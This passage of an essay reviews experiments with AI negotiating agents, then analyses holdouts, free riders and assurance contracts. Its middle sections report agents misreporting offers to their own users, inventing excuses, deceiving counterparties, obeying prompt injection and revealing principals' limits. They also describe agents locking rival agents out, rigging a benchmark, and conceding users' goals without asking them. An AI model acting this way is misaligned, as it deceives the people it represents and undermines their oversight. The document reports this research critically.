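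*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared professional mediators with an AI system that prepares people before they negotiate. Participants trusted the AI about as much as the professionals and felt about as confident of reaching a good agreement. The AI's error in inferring participants' preferences was 36% lower than the professionals'. These measures concern preparation, however, and people who feel well prepared can still fail to reach a deal.

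*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports the closest test of a confidential mediator. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain on their own. An AI system then interviewed each of them privately and proposed a replacement deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time, and participants rated their final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than participants without a mediator did.

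The timing helps because a buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, since the seller could charge more. Once they have a signed deal to fall back on, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier experiment with similar results. Suppliers who knew which location a buyer preferred recommended it 94% of the time after an auction had fixed the price, but only 42% of the time before.

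The AI avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem by leaving the hardest part, reaching a deal, to the people. It then proposes improvements, which rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. It could not help pairs who never reached a deal. Yang and Nyarko had also told participants that they were not competing with each other for the bonus, which makes candour easier than it would be between real rivals.

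### What to tell AI agents

When AI agents do the bargaining, whoever designs the market can decide exactly what each agent knows. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models and found that telling the agents everything often makes outcomes worse, even though hidden values cause the loss.

In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price simultaneously. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The agents know only how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost in one version, and everyone's exact values and costs in another. With exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell only from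 93.6% to 92.0%.

The agents were still in the right pairs, but they had become greedier. As an invented example, suppose a seller with a cost of 20 learns that the buyer would pay up to 80, and the buyer learns the seller's cost. The seller might ask for 70 and the buyer might bid 30. They would then lose a trade worth 60, because each tries to take most of the gain and the auction doesn't let them bid again.

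Exact figures often helped when agents could exchange more messages. When two agents bargained over a single price and could exchange six messages, seven of the ten models did better with exact figures, on a score that rewards both reaching a deal and sharing the gain evenly. Grok 4.7 did much worse. With exact figures, its agents always reached a deal, up from 80% of the time, but a seller who spoke first took 98.7% of the gain. In a barter game with ten kinds of goods, exact values raised total gains for nine models, because good swaps were hard to find without them.

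Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator. In a simpler barter game with two goods, a third copy of the same model proposed a single trade, which both agents had to accept. It came close to the maximum with full information, but with only rankings, the agents did better by talking directly. So precise figures seem most useful to a mediator with no stake in the price. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. In a real dispute, it would have to ask for them, and each side would again have a reason to lie.

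## AI agents as negotiators: what the experiments found

A good AI delegate learns what its principal wants, gets as much of that as possible from a counterparty with other aims, and reports truthfully on the talks. People disagree more about whether it should also be truthful to the other side, but shared limits would be much easier to negotiate if it were. Researchers have tested these abilities mainly by having AI models haggle over invented goods, and occasionally with real people and their belongings.

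### A market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their possessions for a week. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend in a marketplace on the office messaging system. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, and nobody could step in once trading began.

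Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People actually exchanged the goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, and Anthropic did not reveal which one until everyone had answered a survey.

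The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They were not always honest. One agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and made up a story about moving house to explain it. But participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In the two mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, the weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, which is 12–13% of the average price of about $20. One seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found keener buyers as well as haggled better, so the figures may overstate the difference in bargaining skill.

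The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the two sets of trades, 17 preferred those made by Opus and 11 those made by Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

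Anthropic worries that people with worse agents could lose out without knowing it. Another possible explanation for the result is more innocent: people selling things they no longer want may not care much about $3. Both are probably true, but the worry is more serious when the stakes are higher. Outside an experiment, people see only the deal their own agent made and have no parallel market in which to see what a better agent would have got.

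### What the agents did not know

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought a snowboard of the same model the participant already owned, which they discovered only when they came to collect it. The agent had judged the participant's taste correctly but bought something they had no use for.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents miss about their users' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then swapped the books on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books by interest, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's ranking of the same ten.

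After a short conversation, the agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of the ten books in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent choosing between two of these books for its principal would therefore still pick the wrong one nearly four times in ten. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

The agents traded well given the information they had. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. Better bargaining cannot fix this, since an agent can negotiate hard and still get the wrong book.

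More information about the principal would help an AI agent. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, tested how well a language model could predict what people would like on Amazon and the book site Goodreads from only item descriptions and each person's own past reviews. It did about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million records of who had chosen what.

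An agent can therefore learn a lot about people's tastes if they have written about them at length. That is encouraging for negotiating over books, but Krier's agents would trade things like quiet streets and cleaner air, and few people have written down what those are worth to them. An agent that has read all of its principal's correspondence also has more private information it could reveal. Some preferences form only when people see the offers, so no model can learn them from an interview beforehand.

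### Consulting the principal

An agent can instead ask its user about their preferences during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 negotiations, using eight AI models and seven games that ranged from selling a bicycle to dividing camping supplies. In the control condition, both agents received a written description of their users' preferences and bargained alone. In the other condition, one agent had to learn its user's preferences by talking to the user, who was played by another AI model. The user could not see the messages between the two agents, but answered questions and had to approve the final deal.

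When one side's agent consulted a user, that side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. The gain was about 36% when the agents haggled over the price of one good and 26% when they divided $100. In both games, one side's gain is the other's loss. Consulting a user made almost no difference in two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. So users mainly helped their agents take a larger share, and much of the advantage might cancel out if both sides consulted their users.

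The agents with users also behaved worse. In 14.3% of negotiations they misled or pressured their own user, most often by misreporting the talks. For example, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Misconduct towards the other side, mostly false statements about the state of the talks, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. The agents also turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

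This misconduct did not raise payouts, so it looks more like error than a deliberate tactic. Much of it persisted even when the user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". Involving these users did not raise payouts, but their agents still misled or pressured them in 8.6% of negotiations.

Some models mislead or pressure their users far less often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50% of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in under 2%. This range suggests that developers can remove most of the problem. Until they do, requiring people to approve every deal protects them less than it seems to, because they base their approval on what their agent tells them.

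### How well they bargain

Early AI agents made serious mistakes when negotiating for people. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Some buyers exceeded their budget, some sellers sold below cost, and some pairs got stuck in endless haggling. Buyers with generous budgets also settled too soon, although they were told to get the lowest price they could.

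Stronger models are much less likely to agree to deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how much to order and at what price, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The weakest models agreed to contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest in none.

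The agents were slower to agree than they needed to be. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, a $100 deal reached in the third round is worth $81. At the rates used in the study, delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test rather than a forecast, which seems right because an extra round between two AI agents usually takes seconds.

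Agents have been weaker at using what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private priorities. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

The agents understood these lists and referred to them early in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the buyer's list, the seller did worse than with no information, and the buyer did better. A skilled negotiator who learned that the buyer badly wanted fast delivery would offer it in return for a higher price, but these sellers tended to offer it without asking for anything in return. Forcing the agents to name something to ask for with each concession did not make the final deals more efficient. The final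 price depended much more on the first price either agent named than on what the two sides valued.

Cosentino and colleagues used two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may bargain more shrewdly. Even then, the total gain may not rise much, because some of the improvement will be in taking more from the other side.

### Unequal agents

Prices depend on how one agent compares with the other, so better models will not remove the disadvantage of having the weaker agent. If every model improves by the same amount, people with the second-best model may still get worse prices. This matters more in a dispute between a factory and its neighbours than in a race between two large companies, which can both afford the best agent.

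A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it will bargain. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model bargain with each other, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen model that was strongest on other tests kept only 27% when it sold to strong models from the other two companies.

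It is less clear how much a principal can change the outcome by giving better instructions. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell for significantly more, after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, and they did not buy for less. Anthropic also reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions.

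Other evidence suggests that instructions matter. Liang and Xu varied the penalty for delay in each agent's prompt, and this accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. They also cite a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, producing 182,812 negotiations. Its organisers identified the strategy in the instructions as a central influence on the results. One explanation is that remarks about tone, like those in Anthropic's interviews, have little effect, while precise rules about when to concede have a large one. If so, people who can write or buy good instructions will have a further advantage.

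The patience setting can also leave both sides slightly worse off. A buyer in a hurry can gain by telling the agent to bargain as if there were plenty of time, provided the seller believes it, and the seller can do the same. If both do this, neither gains an edge and both wait longer for a deal. Liang and Xu found that talks did go on longer when the prompts included no penalty for delay.

### Honesty towards the other side

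In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether agents exploit private information by misleading the other side. Pairs of agents haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. Both agents knew the good was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit did not apply. Each of the five models reached a deal at least 97% of the time.

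In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own. Another AI model scored the informed agent's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against its own interest. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in the informed role. The exact scores depend on the judging model, but both of the main judges rated Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models in the test, as the least honest, so greater ability evidently has not made these agents more honest.

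It has not made their deceptions profitable either. With every model, the agent that knew both prices got less than half of the gain. For example, when the seller knew both prices, Claude Opus 4.7 buyers took 69% of the gain.

Agents seem to have bargained more boldly because they didn't know the other side's limit. Suppose a seller would accept $1.60 for the rice. A buyer who knows this might open at $1.70, while one who knows only that the limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 might open at $1.25, and the price then settles lower. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. The informed agents also conceded too easily.

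A developer can train an agent to bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding it only for its own profit. Whether it trained as a buyer or as a seller, it got better prices from an untrained opponent and became less honest, although deception was not part of the reward. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

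The researchers then trained one model to play both sides against itself. The trained pair closed fewer deals than the untrained pair, and the total gain fell by as much as 14% of the available value. In one version, the sellers' gain rose by 15% of that value while the buyers' fell by 22%. The incentives are similar to those in the two-firm race, although in that race both sides lose. Each side would like to use a trained agent against an untrained one, but when both use trained agents, they fail to make some deals that untrained agents would have made.

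The experiment covers a single small model, and the large AI companies train their models to be honest as well as capable. Still, it suggests that an agent's honesty depends on what its developer rewards, and customers who pay for better prices will reward price rather than honesty. In negotiations about shared limits, this would undo much of the benefit of easy communication, because a firm would have good reason to doubt a rival's agent when it promises to be careful.

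### Manipulation by the other side

An AI delegate has to read whatever its counterparty sends, so the counterparty can influence it. *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) presents a test based on the duties that a human agent legally owes a client. The AI agent negotiates a refund, bill, deposit or sale for a simulated person, who sets a limit the agent must not cross, a range of offers it must ask about before accepting, and facts it must keep private. In 30% of the situations, the person tightens the limit partway through.

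The agent negotiates against a fixed program. Depending on the trial, the program invents a deadline, claims that a policy forbids a better offer, or tries to get the agent to reveal its limit. It can also hide an instruction in its message, such as an order to accept the deal (prompt injection). If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer.

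Liu first checked that the task was feasible. An agent following simple fixed rules handled 92% of cases correctly and gained, on average, 70% of the best achievable result. That gain fell to zero when Liu added one sentence revealing the person's limit and changed nothing else.

The 17 AI models did much worse. The best handled 75% of cases correctly and the worst 6%. Depending on the model, they revealed the person's limit in 2–80% of cases and followed planted instructions in 5–57% of the cases that contained them. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty, so the number of completed deals is a poor measure of how well an agent serves its principal.

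Liu tested models that anyone can download, many of them small, with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The strongest commercial models would probably do better. Liu's program was also a harsher opponent than today's AI negotiators, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues found often fail to exploit the information they have. But larger models from the same family were not reliably more faithful. Liu tried extra instructions and a software check on one model, and neither helped much.

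People can manipulate agents without technical tricks. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom talked an AI agent running a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

Better models will resist more of these attempts, but attackers can use better models too. An attacker with access to the same model as the victim's agent can also test thousands of messages in private and send the one that works, whereas a swindler trying to fool a human negotiator gets one or two chances before the victim becomes suspicious. If millions of people use that model, the same message may work on many of their agents.

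Principals can partly protect themselves by taking some decisions away from the agent. For example, a simple program could block any sale below the principal's reservation price, however persuasive the buyer is. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. It would have saved the journalists' shop, but it does not stop an agent from revealing the reservation price and then selling at exactly that price.

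### When the principals want incompatible things

In all of these experiments, some deal was usually better for both sides than no deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which the agents could not all carry out their instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They had four hours, no mediator and no rules for settling a conflict. Anthropic repeated the test 120 times with each model.

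With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, the newest model in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Some of these truces came after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access.

In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the others conceded when Rust won.

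This is a large improvement within a few model generations. It is also more relevant to harmful races than haggling over rice is, because the agents stopped a destructive conflict without a court or a contract. However, three copies of one model may agree more easily than agents that rival companies have built and trained to win.

The losing agents in the contest also gave up what their users had asked for without consulting them. That may be sensible when the choice of a programming language is at stake. But a company whose agent had conceded a market to a competitor would probably reject the result and use an agent less willing to concede next time.

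## Holdouts and free riders when negotiation costs nothing

Most experiments with AI negotiators involve two parties. An agreement on shared limits usually needs more, and larger groups can fail to agree even if every message is free, every agent is competent and a court enforces every contract.

When a deal requires everyone's agreement, a party can refuse to agree in order to get a larger share, which makes it a holdout. A free rider is a party that stays out of a deal that can go ahead without it, so that it can enjoy the benefits without paying.

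Suppose ten households want a street light that costs $45 a month, and each would pay up to $10 a month for it. Together they value the light at $100 a month, and an equal split would cost each household $4.50.

If all ten must sign, no household can get the light without signing. But one can refuse to sign unless it pays nothing, and the other nine would rather pay $5 each than go without. A second household can then do the same. The light will still be funded with five such holdouts, with the other five households paying $9 each, but not with six.

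If any group of households can buy the light without the rest, no household can demand payment for its consent. But the light shines on everyone, so a household that stays out gets it free as long as five others pay. The holdouts become free riders, and if six households refuse to pay, the street still has no light.

### Who turns up to bargain

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier accounts of the theorem missed part of what "voluntary" means. People first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. Even flawless bargaining can achieve nothing if too few people take part.

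On the street, a household's gain depends on how many of the other nine take part. The participants split the cost equally and buy the light only if there are at least five of them, because four would pay $45 for something worth $40 to them.

| Other households taking part | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $1 | $0 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $10 |
| 9 | $5.50 | $10 |

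A household gains from joining only if exactly four others join. If five or more others join, they will get the light without it, and its joining only reduces what its neighbours pay.

The households are identical, so suppose each joins with the same probability, *p*. For them to mix in this way, joining and staying out must be equally good on average. The $1 gain, times the chance that exactly four others join, must therefore equal the average cost of joining when the light is coming anyway. Writing *x* for *p*/(1 − *p*), this condition reduces to

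210*x* + 120*x*² + 45*x*³ + 10*x*⁴ + *x*⁵ = 28.

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.124, so each household has about an 11% chance of joining. The chance that at least five join is then 0.26%. Each household gains an average of 1.4 cents a month, compared with $5.50 if all ten took part. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, because one household can't buy the light alone.

There are also much better equilibria, in which exactly five households join and none of the ten wants to change its decision. A payer who left would lose the light, and with it the $1 gain. An outsider who joined would pay $7.50 for a light it already has. There are 252 ways to choose the five payers, and the street gets its light in every one. But payers gain $1 each and outsiders gain $10, so every household would rather be an outsider.

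Dixit and Olson find that outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and that the efficient equilibrium is not robust to even very small transaction costs. On this street, if taking part costs each household just a fifth of a cent, the 11% equilibrium disappears. The only equilibrium in which all ten households behave alike is then the one where nobody joins, though the equilibria with exactly five payers survive.

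AI agents could help a group reach one of those. Krier suggests that agents could base their actions on shared signals, a solution that economists call a correlated equilibrium. For example, a program could draw five households at random each month. Each would be willing to pay, because the light depends on all five, and over time every household would gain an average of $5.50 a month.

But a household can refuse to enter the draw and get $10 every month, while the average gain of the other nine falls to $5. Once six have refused, too few remain to pay for the light. AI could make such refusals more credible. If agents can read each other's code, as ARIA proposes, a household can prove that its agent ignores all invitations to join.

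Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. People did somewhat better than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups, but still fell short of full efficiency. Letting them talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate, which is some evidence against the view that people mainly need easier communication.

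### Reopening the deal

Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, defends Coase on the grounds that the members of a deal can reopen it if it leaves out someone whose participation would add value. In one of Okada's examples, with the stakes set here at $100 each, four people can contribute to a common project, and every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each of the four. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $160. If one stays out and the other three still contribute everything, that person ends up with $220 and the others with $120 each.

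The total is then $580 instead of $640, so all four can gain by bringing the outsider in. If they split the extra $60 equally, the outsider gets $235 and the others get $135 each. Okada proves that if talks are likely enough to resume after each round, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition on what groups can earn together, repeated renegotiation eventually brings everyone in. AI agents that can reopen a contract at almost no cost would fit these assumptions well.

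This is probably the best reply to Dixit and Olson, but it addresses waste better than the temptation to stay out, since the outsider in the example earns $75 more than it would have by joining at the start. Okada's model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's payoffs and that contracts are binding.

Even excluding people who don't pay, which seems a more direct answer, can fail. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy the good cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 8.

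If one family refuses to contribute, the other can buy a cable alone and sell access to it later. If they would split the value of that access equally, the buyer gains 5 from the cheap cable and 4 from the good one, so it chooses the cheap one, and the family that refused gains 10. A family gains more by refusing than by joining, even though the cable's owner could deny it electricity. If both refuse, neither gets electricity. Ellingsen and Paltseva based the example on experience. One of them had rented a summer house on such an island, and the landlord did not want to contribute to a cable.

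### When everyone has a veto

In Krier's example of a developer and fifty homeowners, the site was worth $300,000, or $6,000 per home, and every owner wanted $4,000. If each owner's minimum is instead private and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $8,000, the average is still $4,000, so the site is almost certainly worth more to the developer than the owners' combined minimums.

The developer offers everyone $6,000, and each owner has a three-in-four chance of finding that acceptable. The chance that every owner accepts is 56% with two owners, 6% with ten, and less than one in a million with fifty. The offer can fail without anyone lying or bargaining hard, because in a group of fifty some people will want more than $6,000.

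A more flexible procedure might pay the attached owners more and the others less. But it would have to find out who is attached, and everyone would gain by claiming to be. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that no procedure solves this problem in large groups. If everyone must agree and each person's value is private and independent of the others', then under very mild conditions the probability of reaching an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows.

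Kominers and Weyl (2010) explain why in *Concordance among Holdouts*. In a large group, any one owner's demand is unlikely to be the one that stops the sale, so each owner can safely ask for a high price. Without coercion, the buyer has to pay everyone close to the highest price that any owner might want. Here that is nearly $8,000 per home, and the developer has only $6,000.

As in bargaining between two people, AI could help by reducing uncertainty about the minimum each owner would accept. If the owners' agents could prove that nobody's minimum exceeds $6,000, offering each owner that amount would satisfy them all. Instant communication alone would speed up the negotiation among the fifty but would not keep it from failing.

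### Does Krier's club stop holdouts?

In Krier's bargaining club, each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same price. Krier argues that exaggerating your minimum can only make the deal fail, because "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

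That is right if the developer can do without some of the owners. Suppose the building needs any thirty of the fifty plots. The club could sell the thirty with the lowest minimums, each at the thirty-first lowest minimum. A seller's stated minimum then doesn't affect the price they receive, so owners do best by reporting their true minimums.

If the developer needs all fifty plots, no owner is left over to set the price. A common price that every owner will accept must be at least the highest minimum entered, so the owner who enters that minimum sets the price for everyone.

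An owner whose true minimum is $4,000 might think the developer's maximum price per home is equally likely to be anywhere from $4,000 to $8,000. If the other owners all enter less than $4,000, an honest report sets the price at $4,000 and gains this owner nothing, while entering $6,000 gains $2,000 half the time. If another owner enters more than $6,000, the choice between the two numbers makes no difference. So entering $6,000 is at least as good as telling the truth whatever the others enter, and every owner has a similar reason to exaggerate.

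The club could restore honesty by letting the developer name a price that each owner can only accept or reject. But this is the same as the $6,000 offer, which fifty owners almost never all accept. Kominers and Weyl make the general point that removing the incentive to misreport does not remove the holdout problem.

### Taxing the price people name

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices anyway, and would charge them a fee modelled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners declare what their property is worth to them and regularly pay a percentage of that figure. Someone who claims $10 million to block a building pays tax on $10 million. In the usual version of the tax, anyone may also buy the property at the declared price, which discourages owners from declaring too little.

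A family might own a house that would sell for $400,000 but refuse to leave for less than $700,000 because they have adapted it for a disabled child. Under a 2% annual tax on declared value, they owe $14,000 if they declare honestly. A neighbour with an identical house and no special attachment owes $8,000. The family pays an extra $6,000 a year because they are attached to their home, the same extra amount as a bluffer who declared $700,000.

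The family will therefore be tempted to declare less. Raising the declared price by $1 costs them 2 cents a year in tax and earns them an extra $1 only if somebody buys. It might also put off a buyer, but at the honest price they are indifferent between selling and staying, so losing that buyer would not hurt them. Declaring the honest price is therefore best for them only when the tax rate equals the yearly chance of a sale at that price. Few people would pay $700,000 for a $400,000 house, and if the yearly chance is one in 1,000, the last dollar declared costs 2 cents and brings in a tenth of a cent on average. The family does better to declare less and risk losing the house for less than it is worth to them.

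No single tax rate can make every owner declare their true valuation, because the chance of a sale differs between owners. An AI agent could work out the best figure to declare, but it would still have to trade off a higher tax against a higher risk of eviction. If the fee applied only to people who block a project, with no forced sale, it would be a charge for objecting, and a rich bluffer could afford it more easily than the family.

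Krier also says that these clubs can be voluntary. If so, an owner who faces a fee for naming a high price can leave the club, keep the veto and bargain alone. The fee therefore works only if somebody can collect it from owners who don't want to pay.

Krier also proposes that any coalition that vetoes a project should reimburse everyone who loses by the veto, such as tenants who would have had lower rents. This would make holding out expensive. It would also take away homeowners' right to block the project and make them buy it back, and it would give tenants a reason to exaggerate their losses. The free-rider problem would return too, because homeowners who wanted to stop the project would have to raise the money among themselves, and each would hope that the others would pay.

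### Deals that keep coming apart

Three parties can have trouble settling on a deal even if nobody stays out or hides anything. Aivazian and Callen showed this with an example of two polluters and a laundry. Compared with acting alone, any two of the firms can gain a total of $4,000 by cooperating, and all three can gain a total of $5,000. However the three split the $5,000, some pair gets less than $4,000 and would do better by leaving to make its own deal.

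Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, calculated where repeatedly switching partners would lead if each new pair split its extra gain equally. After a few rounds, the firms' average profits settle at about $1,333 more than each would earn alone. In the three-way deal that Aivazian and Callen started from, the gains were $1,750, $1,750 and $1,500, so all three firms lose by switching. Coase therefore expected them to accept penalty clauses. A polluter that started up again might owe the laundry $10,000, and if the laundry made a separate deal with one polluter, it might owe the other $20,000. Ellingsen and Paltseva add that if a theory finds no stable outcome, it has made no prediction, which is different from predicting a bad outcome.

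Cheaper contracts could make this problem worse. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, consider a fixed cost for every contract, however many firms sign it. If that cost is $2,500, a pair of firms gains $1,500 and all three together gain $2,500, which they can divide so that no pair would do better by leaving. If the cost falls to $500, a pair gains $3,500 and all three gain $4,500, but the three-way deal would need to gain $5,250 to be stable.

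Whether AI makes agreements more stable depends on which costs it cuts. Aivazian and Callen showed that costs which rise steeply with the number of signatories make large deals less stable, and AI might cut those costs most. Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation can also stabilise a deal, if a firm that keeps breaking agreements finds it harder to persuade new partners. AI agents that record every broken agreement might strengthen this effect. But where neither reputation nor penalties make a firm keep its agreements, AI agents that draft contracts in seconds mainly give it more chances to leave one deal for another.

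### Waiting for enough signatures

An assurance contract binds only if enough people sign it, and otherwise nobody pays. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, and so do many treaties. On the street with the light, a contract that needed all ten signatures would end free riding, because a household that refused to sign would lose the light.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this with 72 people in groups of six. In each of 20 rounds, each group voted on how many members an agreement would need, and then each person decided whether to join. In the simplest version, a contribution cost the giver 10 and was worth 4.5 to every group member.

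When all six contributions were useful, groups chose a six-member requirement 72% of the time, and all six people joined in a clear majority of rounds. In other sessions, contributions beyond the third were worthless, so an agreement among three was best. Three-member agreements formed in only 23% of those rounds, and unnecessarily large six-member agreements formed in 18%.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute the difference to a dislike of inequality. In a three-person agreement, members got 13.5 and outsiders got 23.5. People whose signatures were essential sometimes refused to sign, giving up 3.5 to stop others from free riding. An AI agent designed only to maximize money would have signed, even though its principal might not have wanted it to.

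Demanding terms also discourage people from joining coalitions. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010) that few players joined when the rules required members to take full account of one another's interests.

Another weakness is that the signatories may not follow through on the threat to go without the light if anyone refuses. If nine of the ten households sign and one refuses, the contract lapses. But the light is still worth $90 to the nine and costs $45, so they would gain from writing a new contract without the tenth. A household that foresees this can refuse from the start. Software already makes it easy to collect and refund pledges, but it also makes the second contract easy to arrange, which weakens the threat that made the first one work. Quick renegotiation would therefore help a household stay out, although it brings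 people in under Okada's assumptions.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays the signatories a bonus if the contract fails. Suppose an entrepreneur charges each household $5 for the light, requires all ten signatures, and pays every signatory $1 if anyone refuses. If the other nine sign, a household gains $5 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the household still gains $1 by signing. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all ten sign, and the entrepreneur makes a $5 profit and pays no bonuses.

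This works well when the entrepreneur knows what the light is worth to everyone. But a household that values it at only $3 has good reason to refuse if it expects the others to sign, and the entrepreneur then owes $9 in bonuses. A household that likes the light can pretend to value it just as little, since the entrepreneur would rather pay almost $9 for the last signature than lose the deal. Requiring only five signatures would remove the veto, but then a household that expected five others to sign would do better not to sign.

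AI could make these contracts safer to offer by estimating in advance what people are willing to pay. That would help most with small local projects, where an entrepreneur can afford an occasional mistake.

### Overriding a refusal

A simple majority vote removes the individual veto, but it doesn't account for how much each owner minds selling. Twenty-six homeowners who are indifferent to their houses could force twenty-four who love theirs to sell. Kominers and Weyl propose a compromise in which every owner has a predetermined share of any offer, and an owner who changes the group's decision pays a tax equal to the harm that change does to the others.

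For example, suppose three owners have equal shares and a developer offers $15,000, or $5,000 each. The true minimums they would accept are $2,000, $3,500 and $7,500, which add up to $13,000, so the sale is worthwhile. The third owner would lose $2,500 from the sale and could block it by claiming a minimum of $10,000. But that owner would then owe a central authority a tax of $4,500, the amount the other two would have gained. Blocking the sale would cost the third owner more than it saves, so the sale goes ahead.

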